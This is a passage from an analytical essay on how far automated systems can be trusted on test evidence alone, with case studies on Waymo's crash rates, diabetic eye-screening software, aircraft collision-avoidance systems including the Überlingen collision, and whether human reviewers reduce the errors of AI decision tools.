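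The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo reports a larger reduction for injury crashes.

The critics mostly dispute what the figures cover. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as the exception to the IIHS result, although Waymo's own figures put injury crashes there 84% below the benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars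 drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence of how the cars would do on them or on farm tracks.

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because it hopes to prevent drunk drivers' crashes too. But a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi home would want a stricter benchmark.

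None of these objections comes close to cancelling the difference in injury crashes on the streets where the cars already drive. Waymo's results make a good case for trusting the cars on those streets, without anyone having to explain why a car braked or changed lanes. But most of the evidence came from carrying paying passengers, after regulators had already allowed the cars on the road.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

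Medical screening needs far less testing because errors are common enough to measure. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic. It decides whether to send the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

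Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, published the pivotal trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American primary care sites. A specialist reading centre separately graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and 819 people had results from both the software and the centre. The software caught 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its *specificity*). Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

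Only 198 of the 819 had the disease, and sensitivity is calculated from those 198 alone. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

Missing about one in eight sick people is more tolerable here than a similar error rate would be in an aircraft. A patient whom the software misses should get another test in a year, and the realistic alternative is often no examination at all, which would detect no disease. In a randomised trial of 164 young people, published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those whom the clinic referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The trial measured whether people were examined, not whether the software was right.

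Other retinal software has had more trouble outside its original tests. Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven systems on images from 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, and reported in 2021 that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In Thailand, Emma Beede and colleagues studied a Google system in clinics where nurses took the photographs, often in poor light. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to read, and patients whose images failed might have to travel to another clinic, even if their eyes were healthy. In the IDx-DR trial, only about 4% of patients had images the software couldn't use.

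### What a test result does not carry over to

The veterans' results show that a *new population* can change a system's accuracy. Even when accuracy stays the same, the meaning of a positive result can change. In the IDx-DR trial, 24% of the people had the disease. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the chance that someone with a positive result is really ill is

(0.24 × 0.872)/(0.24 × 0.872 + 0.76 × 0.093) ≈ 75%

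If a clinic tests a group in which only 5% have the disease, the same formula gives 33%, so two out of three referrals would be false alarms. The local eye specialists might not have time for them.

Strictly speaking, a new version is a new system. Waymo kept changing its software over the years it accumulated its miles, so the total describes a series of versions, not just the one on the road today. Starting again after every update would be wasteful, and developers can rerun old cases to check that a change hasn't broken anything. But they can only rerun situations they have on record, and a new fault may appear in others. Deciding how much of the old record still counts means judging how much the software has changed, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

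*Rare conditions* may be missing from a test. A system that always fails in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases would still get through 3,000 random trials without a failure about 74% of the time. Testers can address this by looking for the rare cases deliberately. Three hundred examples without a failure would show that the system fails in fewer than 1% of such cases, while a random sample would need about 3 million cases to include that many. Collision avoidance engineers do something similar when they simulate dangerous encounters between aircraft, but this approach works only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

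*Adversaries* undermine the statistics more thoroughly, because they choose the inputs. A filter might wrongly approve only one advertisement in a million when honest businesses submit them. But a fraudster who finds wording that gets through will keep using it, and the filter will wrongly approve it every time. Random testing provides almost no evidence of how hard such wording is to find. A better test is to pay skilled people to look for it, though if they fail, that shows only that those people couldn't find it in the time they had.

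### When proof can replace testing

A proof covers every case, including rare ones and those an attacker might create. It can therefore replace testing for some software, if engineers can write down exactly what the software should do and what they are assuming about its surroundings.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not name one that already qualified. Proof has made real progress since then. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. Other researchers have proved that the main parts of CompCert work correctly. CompCert is a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several compilers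 with random programs and reported in 2011 that the proved parts of CompCert had none of the translation errors they found in all the others.

Checking a proof by computer addresses the worry that the proof contains a mistake, but not what Littlewood and Strigini considered the more fundamental problem, which is that a proof is about a formal description rather than the actual machine. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the processor works correctly. And if the specification is incomplete in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, leaving out something people need, software proved to match it will leave that out too.

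For most of the systems discussed here, engineers can therefore prove only some parts correct, and testing has to cover whatever they can't specify. They could prove that a sorting machine never prints a code that is missing from the directory, but not that it reads handwriting correctly, because nobody can define a handwritten 7 in terms of dots of ink. They could prove that a driverless car keeps a safe distance from every object it has detected, given assumptions about braking, but not that it will detect a cyclist.

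Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and proof are evidence that software has no faults at all, rather than that it fails at a particular rate. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. That may be easier to defend than a claim about a billion hours, but engineers still have to justify the 99%. They complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

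### Looking for faults that performance tests miss

A system can also pass its tests for the wrong reasons. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should examine how a model produces its answers as well as count how many are right. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. The translation is valid and would pass an accuracy test, because Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't specify one. But the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men, which could cause errors elsewhere.

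Another of their examples comes from tests of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Some models got many answers right even when researchers showed them only one of the two sentences. The models had learned which words tended to go with which answer, a shortcut that would probably fail on differently written text.

Lee and colleagues think interpretation could help researchers repair known errors, detect bad reasoning behind correct answers, and predict failures before they happen. But it can do this only if its claims are falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible, and able to predict what the model will do in new cases. They judge that none of four widely used families of interpretation methods meets all three standards.

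Their translation example shows why this is hard. Imagine that every doctor in the training text is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds a part of the network that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. It might represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it is only following the grammar. Nothing in the training text can distinguish the two. The researcher has to test the model on a sentence that separates them, such as one about a male nurse.

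That is a test of the model's results, as was the experiment with the missing sentence. This supports the case for relying on results, because interpretation may suggest where to look, but people believe the diagnosis only when the model behaves as the diagnosis predicts. London's medical examples make a similar point about convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. An inspection method also has an error rate. Researchers could measure it by planting known faults in some models and counting how many the inspectors find, and how many they report in models that have none.

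Interpretation is more useful when results come too late or not at all. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so more data of the same kind won't show how many refusals were wrong. If the lender uses a short formula, anyone can read it and ask why a postcode counts against an applicant. Lee and colleagues judge that the methods for interpreting a large neural network aren't yet reliable enough to show that it is free of such a fault.

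## Following a system without knowing its reasons: aircraft collision avoidance

Pilots already rely on tested collision avoidance equipment without hearing the reasons for its instructions at the time. When it instructs them to climb or descend, they should start to do so within about five seconds.

Collision avoidance equipment is the last of three layers of protection. Airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, and air traffic controllers separate those that still come close. The equipment deals with conflicts that both layers miss, usually in the final minute, and works independently of anything on the ground. The usual equipment is TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management. The US Congress made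 it compulsory for some aircraft after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people.

### How TCAS II chooses an instruction

About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that identify them to air traffic control. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. TCAS II can measure direction only roughly, which is one reason its instructions never include a turn. It can't detect aircraft that lack a working transponder. In 2006, a business jet's transponder stopped working without its crew noticing, and the jet collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing.

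TCAS II then applies two tests. The *range test* is mainly about time, because a fast aircraft ten miles away can be more dangerous than a slow one at three. In its simplest form, the time to the closest point is the distance divided by the closing speed. Two airliners 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds left. The simple formula fails when aircraft drift together slowly, since a small turn could suddenly bring them into contact. The software therefore uses

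time = (*r* − *D*²/*r*)/*v*

where *r* is the distance, *v* is the closing speed, and *D* is a safety distance, set at 1.1 nautical miles at high altitude. For the two airliners, the correction makes less than a second's difference. For two aircraft 1.4 nautical miles apart and closing at only 60 knots, it cuts the estimate from 84 seconds to 32. Above 20,000 feet, the range test is met at 35 seconds, so the second pair would meet it too.

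The other aircraft meets the *altitude test* if the two aircraft are within 600 to 800 feet of each other in altitude, depending on how high they are, or soon will be. If it meets both tests, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, an instruction telling the pilots how to climb, descend or level off. TCAS II normally warns the pilots of nearby traffic first, up to 48 seconds before the closest point, so that they can look for the other aircraft and get ready. These times are shorter near the ground, and TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet.

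To choose the advisory, the software first projects what would happen if the pilot climbed and if the pilot descended, assuming a five-second delay before the pilot responds. It normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, but where possible it avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude. It then looks for the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the aircraft need 400 feet of separation and the software has chosen "down". The options are to slow the climb, stop the climb, descend at 1,500 feet a minute or descend at 2,500. The first two leave less than 400 feet, so the software tells the pilot to descend at 1,500.

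If both aircraft have the equipment, they must not dodge in the same direction. Each transponder has a fixed address, and the aircraft with the lower one has priority. If it is going to descend, it sends the other a message not to descend, and the other then chooses among the upward options. Both systems reassess the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. The pilots hear "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off" and see the vertical speeds to fly marked in green and those to avoid in red.

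### ACAS Xa: a table in place of rules

People wrote the rules of TCAS II, and anyone can read them in the published standard, but they are still difficult to change. Katz and colleagues explain that altering one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in unpredictable ways, so even small changes require extensive analysis. TCAS II also produced more unnecessary advisories as air traffic grew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded work on a successor, ACAS X, since 2009.

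ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. Each entry describes a situation by the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the advisory already in force. The table gives the expected cost of every possible advisory in that situation, including no advisory.

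The designers decide what should be costly. A collision has a very high cost, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a much lower one. They also supply a model of how aircraft are likely to move and how quickly pilots respond. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

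Here *Q* is the expected cost of giving advisory *a* in situation *s*, and *c* is its immediate cost. *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best choice available at that point.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 20 to an advisory (both figures are invented). If the chance of a collision is 1% without an advisory and 0.1% with an instruction to climb, the expected penalties are 100 and 30, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chances are ten times smaller, the expected penalties are 10 and 21, so it issues no advisory. In flight, the exact situation is uncertain, so the software averages each advisory's penalty over the situations that fit its measurements, weighting likelier ones more heavily, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

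Some table entries look strange. In a simplified table that Katz and colleagues plot, the best choice in one region just before impact is no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision. The table also recommends waiting when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, since it isn't yet clear which will end up higher. Both results came from the costs and the model, rather than from rules written for these cases.

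The European Union (2025) now requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or can carry more than 19 passengers to have either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS II. When the rule was new, EUROCONTROL said it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe.

### Who flies the manoeuvre

Collision avoidance equipment computes its advisories automatically, but on most aircraft the pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. This differs from ordinary human review because international rules leave the pilot very little room to judge whether an advisory is right. The pilot must respond at once unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. A stall warning, for example, takes precedence. Even then, the pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

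Some Airbus aircraft do automate the last step. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, it starts the manoeuvre within five seconds. It aims for 200 feet a minute beyond the required vertical speed, so that the pilots can more easily check that it is responding. They can take over at any time. All A350s and A380s have this function, as do newer A320s and A330s. In September 2021, about a third of the A320 family and about a third of A330s were flying with it enabled. This is full automation with human review, because the manoeuvre takes effect unless a pilot intervenes.

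Collision avoidance can be more automated on drones. ACAS Xu, the version for larger remotely piloted aircraft, can direct them to turn as well as climb or descend, and manufacturers can add an automatic response that the remote pilot can override. Some drone systems will start the manoeuvre themselves if the remote pilot doesn't respond. Small drones normally respond automatically. The designers of their version, ACAS sXu, expect the aircraft to react within a second, compared with 5 to 10 seconds when a remote pilot has to respond, which is a large difference when the whole encounter may last half a minute. ACAS Xu was not yet approved for use in European airspace in April 2025.

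### Simulated encounters and risk ratios

Airliners collide too rarely for anyone to compare two systems by counting accidents. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transport at about one collision in 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore compare systems in simulated encounters. For ACAS X, they started from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the occasions when aircraft came close, and built a statistical model of how aircraft behave in those encounters. The model generates starting positions and speeds, then moves the aircraft forward step by step, so the engineers can run the same encounters with and without the system.

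They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system/risk of collision without it

A perfect system would score 0%, and a useless one 100%. The published figures vary a good deal:

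| System and conditions | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, one aircraft equipped (American modelling) | about 12.5% |
| TCAS II, both equipped and both pilots respond (American modelling) | about 1.6% |
| TCAS II, European study | 4.9% |
| ACAS Xa, European study | 3.7% to 4.2% |

The American figures come from Katz and colleagues, who report that TCAS II cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 when the other aircraft has no equipment and 62 when both aircraft are equipped and coordinate. The first figure is lower because an unequipped aircraft may manoeuvre in a way that creates a new conflict, whereas coordinated aircraft both move away from each other. The European study used a different set of encounters and also simulated some in which only one aircraft was equipped, which probably helps explain why its figure for TCAS II lies between these two. Its results for ACAS Xa depend on whether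 the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position.

The European figures are also *logic* risk ratios. They measure the quality of the software's decisions and leave out other weaknesses, such as poor tracking of the other aircraft. The 1.6% figure is therefore the best case for the risk that remains in ordinary flying.

A risk ratio adds together two kinds of failure. *Unresolved* risk comes from collisions that the system fails to prevent. *Induced* risk comes from collisions that the system causes between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. If there would be 1,000 near collisions without TCAS II and 49 with it, the ratio is 4.9%. If 40 of the 49 were unresolved and 9 induced (the split is invented), the system would have prevented 960 and caused 9. Engineers might lower the total by accepting a few more induced collisions to prevent many more of the unresolved ones. The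 people put at risk by that choice could not see it from the total alone.

Even when the newer system is safer on average, the older one can do better in some types of encounter. In the European study, ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS II and still reduced the risk further. But TCAS II was more effective when both aircraft had collision avoidance equipment and were flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa also issued an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The encounters in which it issued none all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and further simulations showed no harm to safety.

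Simulation results depend on the assumptions behind them, so the developers also flew ACAS Xa in 279 scripted encounters and then for nine months on ordinary flights across the United States. The scripted flights exposed several performance problems and helped them correct their simulation tools. The ordinary flights led them to change the system's traffic warnings and tracking.

The accident record is consistent with the simulations but can't confirm the risk ratios. Between 1970 and 2025, the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport fell by a factor of nearly a hundred while flying increased eightfold. Radar, procedures and training also improved over that period, so TCAS II accounts for only part of the decline. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, the first such accident anywhere in nine years. Katz and colleagues say TCAS performed as intended.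 The aircraft were close to the ground, where it issues no resolution advisories, and the risk ratios for the software's choices don't cover such encounters.

### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL calls the pilot's response the single most important factor in how well TCAS II performs. Pilots get little practice outside training because resolution advisories are rare, occurring about once every 3,000 flights on short and medium routes.

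*The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS Mode Selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. It assessed 1,176 advisories and found that pilots often didn't fly them correctly. In the worst categories, pilots complied correctly with about a third of advisories. According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, EUROCONTROL found that pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and flew 34% in the opposite direction.

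Those percentages depend heavily on how compliance is measured. An aircraft that is descending when the pilot hears "Climb, climb" will keep descending for a few seconds whatever the pilot does, and a measurement taken in that time could count this as disobedience. Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method that allows for the time needed to change direction. Radar also reports advisories with a delay, so the aircraft's own flight data would be more accurate. Even with these allowances, compliance was well below what the designers of TCAS II assume.

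Pilots ignore or contradict advisories for several reasons. They may obey a controller instead, misunderstand the advisory, or think they can see the other aircraft and judge the distance themselves, though they may be looking at the wrong one. Many advisories also seem unnecessary. A typical one occurs when a climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another. TCAS II has no information about the altitude at which the autopilot is set to stop the climb, so it projects that the aircraft will keep climbing into the other's path.

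One cause of wrong responses, unclear wording, was easier to fix. An older advisory told pilots "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to mean that they should slow their climb or descent. In French airspace in 2004 and 2005, researchers found 15 cases in which pilots did the opposite. The current version is "Level off, level off". Giving those pilots a reason for the unclear instruction might not have helped.

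Ignoring an advisory can also affect the other aircraft. The two systems coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, and each advisory is based on the other being followed. According to EUROCONTROL, a pilot who ignores an advisory can leave the other aircraft less well protected than if the pilot's own aircraft had no collision avoidance equipment. In three large European terminal areas during the winter of 2007–08, radar recorded about 200 advisories, and non-compliance led to five very close encounters. In the year of data that Michalski and Drozdowski used, however, the aircraft usually passed more than 800 feet apart vertically, and only 1.1% of cases came within both 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally.

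In the European study, ACAS Xa's safety advantage over TCAS II was 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories, but about 47% when one of them didn't.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the collision avoidance system TCAS II, which issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. This would have separated them, but the controller, who didn't know about either advisory, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS II, and the two aircraft collided while descending. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

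Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0, which could reverse an advisory that was no longer working. An order to the Boeing to climb would have taken it away from the descending Tupolev. But because of a software flaw, the system didn't reverse an advisory if two aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude.

A similar conflict 17 months earlier had nearly caused a much larger disaster near Yaizu in Japan, involving two aircraft with 677 people on board. A Boeing 747 descended on a controller's instruction although its advisory was to climb, while a DC-10 followed its own advisory to descend. The crews saw each other and swerved at the last moment, injuring 100 people on the Boeing. A bulletin from EUROCONTROL (2002), published in the month of the Überlingen collision, described another such case. A controller dealing with a different conflict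 gave a Boeing 737 a late instruction to descend, seconds before TCAS II told the oncoming aircraft to descend as well.

The rules soon became clearer. On 30 August 2002, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, wrote to its member states in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), asking them to make sure their manuals stressed that pilots should follow advisories and never manoeuvre against one, even if a controller gave a conflicting instruction. Pilots now report an advisory by saying "TCAS RA" to the controller, who must then stop directing the aircraft until the conflict is over. Some countries also show advisories automatically on controllers' screens, with a delay of up to several seconds.

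The software took much longer to change. Version 7.1 detects when two converging aircraft are both climbing or both descending. If one pilot isn't following the advisory, it reverses the advisory for the pilot who is, provided that at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. The standard for version 7.1 came out in 2008, but it became compulsory for larger aircraft in Europe only in December 2015. The pattern that version 7.0 couldn't handle occurred eight more times in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

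The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory instructions and no reason for either. If TCAS II had told them that the other aircraft was about to descend, they would have had strong grounds for ignoring the controller. This is the best argument for giving pilots a reason during an encounter. But the crew would have had only a few seconds to hear the reason, believe it and weigh it against the controller's instruction, and the advisory might have changed in that time. Pilots don't even tell controllers whether an advisory is to climb or descend, because the direction can reverse before the controller acts on it.

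A fixed rule that the advisory takes priority over the controller's instruction means that nobody has to weigh one against the other. There are good reasons for the rule. TCAS II updates its picture every second, while a controller's radar takes 4 to 10 seconds. It has its own aircraft's altitude to within a foot, and it coordinates with the other aircraft, though the controller can't see this coordination. Pilots can therefore learn on the ground why they should trust advisories in general, even though nobody explains the one they are following.

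### Explaining an advisory afterwards

EUROCONTROL says that a pilot can't tell during an encounter whether an advisory is necessary, and shouldn't try. Above 10,000 feet, an advisory is officially a nuisance unless, without it, the aircraft would at some moment have been less than 750 feet apart vertically and less than 2 nautical miles apart horizontally. Pilots can't apply this definition during an encounter because it depends on the paths the aircraft would have flown if TCAS II had issued no advisory, and neither crew knows the other's intentions.

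Investigators can do this later because the equipment leaves good records. Each advisory goes out by radio as it happens, flight recorders store what the aircraft did, and radar stores where both aircraft were. EUROCONTROL's software can replay an encounter and simulate the cockpit instruments. TCAS II always produces the same output from the same inputs, so investigators can also change the facts and ask what would have happened if the pilot had obeyed, if one aircraft had carried no equipment, or if there had been no advisory. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect a useful explanation to answer questions of this kind.

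An advisory that seems wrong can have a complete technical explanation. At several airports, aircraft on parallel approaches, about 600 feet apart vertically and a nautical mile horizontally, received advisories they didn't need, and some crews had to abandon their landings. The advisories seemed to break the system's rules because the distance and the estimated time were both above the limits. Analysts found that the software was using an earlier, smaller estimate of the time. The estimate is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed, so it becomes very large when they are about to pass close by without colliding and that speed drops towards zero. The designers had stopped it from rising once the aircraft were within 1.7 nautical miles, so that there would still be time for a warning if one of them suddenly turned. No pilot could have worked that out during an approach,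 and EUROCONTROL tells pilots to follow even these advisories.

With TCAS II, investigators can name the rule that produced an advisory. ACAS Xa, like TCAS II, always gives the same output for the same inputs, so investigators will be able to replay an encounter, list the cost of every option and find out which change in the inputs would have led to a different choice. But no single rule will explain why climbing had a cost of 30 and not 40. For that, they will have to go back to the costs the designers chose and the model of how aircraft move.

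## Finding out whether a human reviewer reduces errors

Aviation rules give pilots almost no discretion to disregard an advisory. Most other automated decisions allow more time, so organisations often have a person check the output. A reviewer can introduce errors by overturning correct outputs, so organisations need to test their usual assumption that review can only reduce errors.

### Comparing three error rates

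The test is to compare the error rates of the system alone, the reviewer alone, and the two together on the same cases. If reviewers get only the hard cases, as USPS's keyers do, they will look less accurate than they are. Someone also has to establish the right answers without relying on either the system or the reviewer.

Suppose an agency runs the test on 1,000 benefit claims, with these invented results:

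| Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 |
| System alone | 50 |
| System, with the person reviewing every decision | 60 |

The reviewer corrects 30 of the system's 50 errors but overturns 40 of its 950 correct decisions, which leaves 20 + 40 = 60 errors, 10 more than the system makes without review. The agency might miss this and conclude that the combination works well if it compared only its staff's work before and after it bought the system, because it would see errors fall from 100 to 60.

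In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

and review reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

In the example, *c* is 60%, so the reviewer reduces errors only if *o* is below 3.2%. It is 4.2%, so the reviewer adds errors. If engineers cut the system's error rate to 1% and the reviewer still caught 60% of the errors, *o* would have to be below 0.6%. A reviewer who once reduced errors can therefore start adding them when the system improves, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

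A small test can mislead because only the decisions that the reviewer changed, here 70, affect the result. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the numbers of helpful and harmful changes would typically differ by about √70, or 8, so the observed difference of 10 could easily be luck. With 4,000 claims and the same rates, the difference would be 40, while the typical difference from chance would be about 17, so luck would be a poor explanation.

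Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If each of the 30 corrected errors would have left a family without income, and each of the 40 new ones only delays a payment by a day, the review is worth having.

### Experiments with people, systems and both together

Green and Chen made all three comparisons for bail decisions in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They trained a model on American court records to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. They then recruited 554 people online, each of whom estimated this risk for 25 real defendants. Some participants saw only a description of the defendant, while others also saw the model's estimate. The courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew how each case had turned out.

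| Who estimates the risk | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score for each estimate is 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. The false positive rate is the share of defendants who kept to the terms but were classed as risky, using a cut-off of 50%. The model's estimates helped people, but only 23.7% of those who saw them scored higher than the model. People who were more confident in their predictions tended to do worse.

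The model itself was not very good. In the full set of records, 29.8% of released defendants broke the terms of their release. If the defendants in the experiment were similar, answering "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79.

The participants also introduced a bias. When the model's estimate was higher than they would have given unaided, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants. But the participants were not judges, and apart from the defendant's race and gender they saw only the facts the model had used, so they had little to add.

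A trial with a real judge had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either released someone on a signature or required cash bail. They randomised whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation.

Such a trial has a gap in its data, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation gets round this. Let *w* be the share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. Then

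share wrongly required to post bail = *w* − share released on a signature who behaved well

Nobody knows *w*, but on average it is the same whether or not the judge sees the recommendation, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30% of hearings when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. Following the tool automatically would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, largely because the tool would have required bail from more people who didn't need it.

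One possible reason is that the judge had more information than the tool, which used only age and eight or so facts about criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review *Man and Machine* (2026) gives remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of things a judge can consider and a risk tool can't. But judges also respond to noise, such as a defendant's manner or their own fatigue. The review concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence about when this improves decisions.

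Results from many other tasks show a similar split. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

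Two of the experiments, by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, also can't tell whether the AI's recommendation is good.

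These experiments mostly predate generative AI, but the pattern has continued. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't report how the AI did alone. The three researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the agreement with the 2024 results makes a large mistake less likely.

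### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the usual practice. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each examination with a score in the highest range, and one radiologist read each of the others.

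The radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a report on the trial by ecancer (2026).

The researchers calculated those percentages by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the number found either then or before the next screening. Finding more slow-growing tumours would raise the percentage even if just as many women fell ill between screenings. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that software can take over much of the second radiologist's work than that it will save lives.

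The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but not whether radiologists reduce the AI's errors, because it had no group in which the software decided alone. Unlike in most experiments on human review, the software determined how many people looked at each examination. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. In their 2026 analysis, dividing the work was correlated with better results.

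### Automation bias and explanations

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it. Green and Chen describe two common forms, in which people either fail to notice that a system has gone wrong or follow its output despite information that contradicts it.

Experts follow wrong suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45% when the suggestion was wrong.

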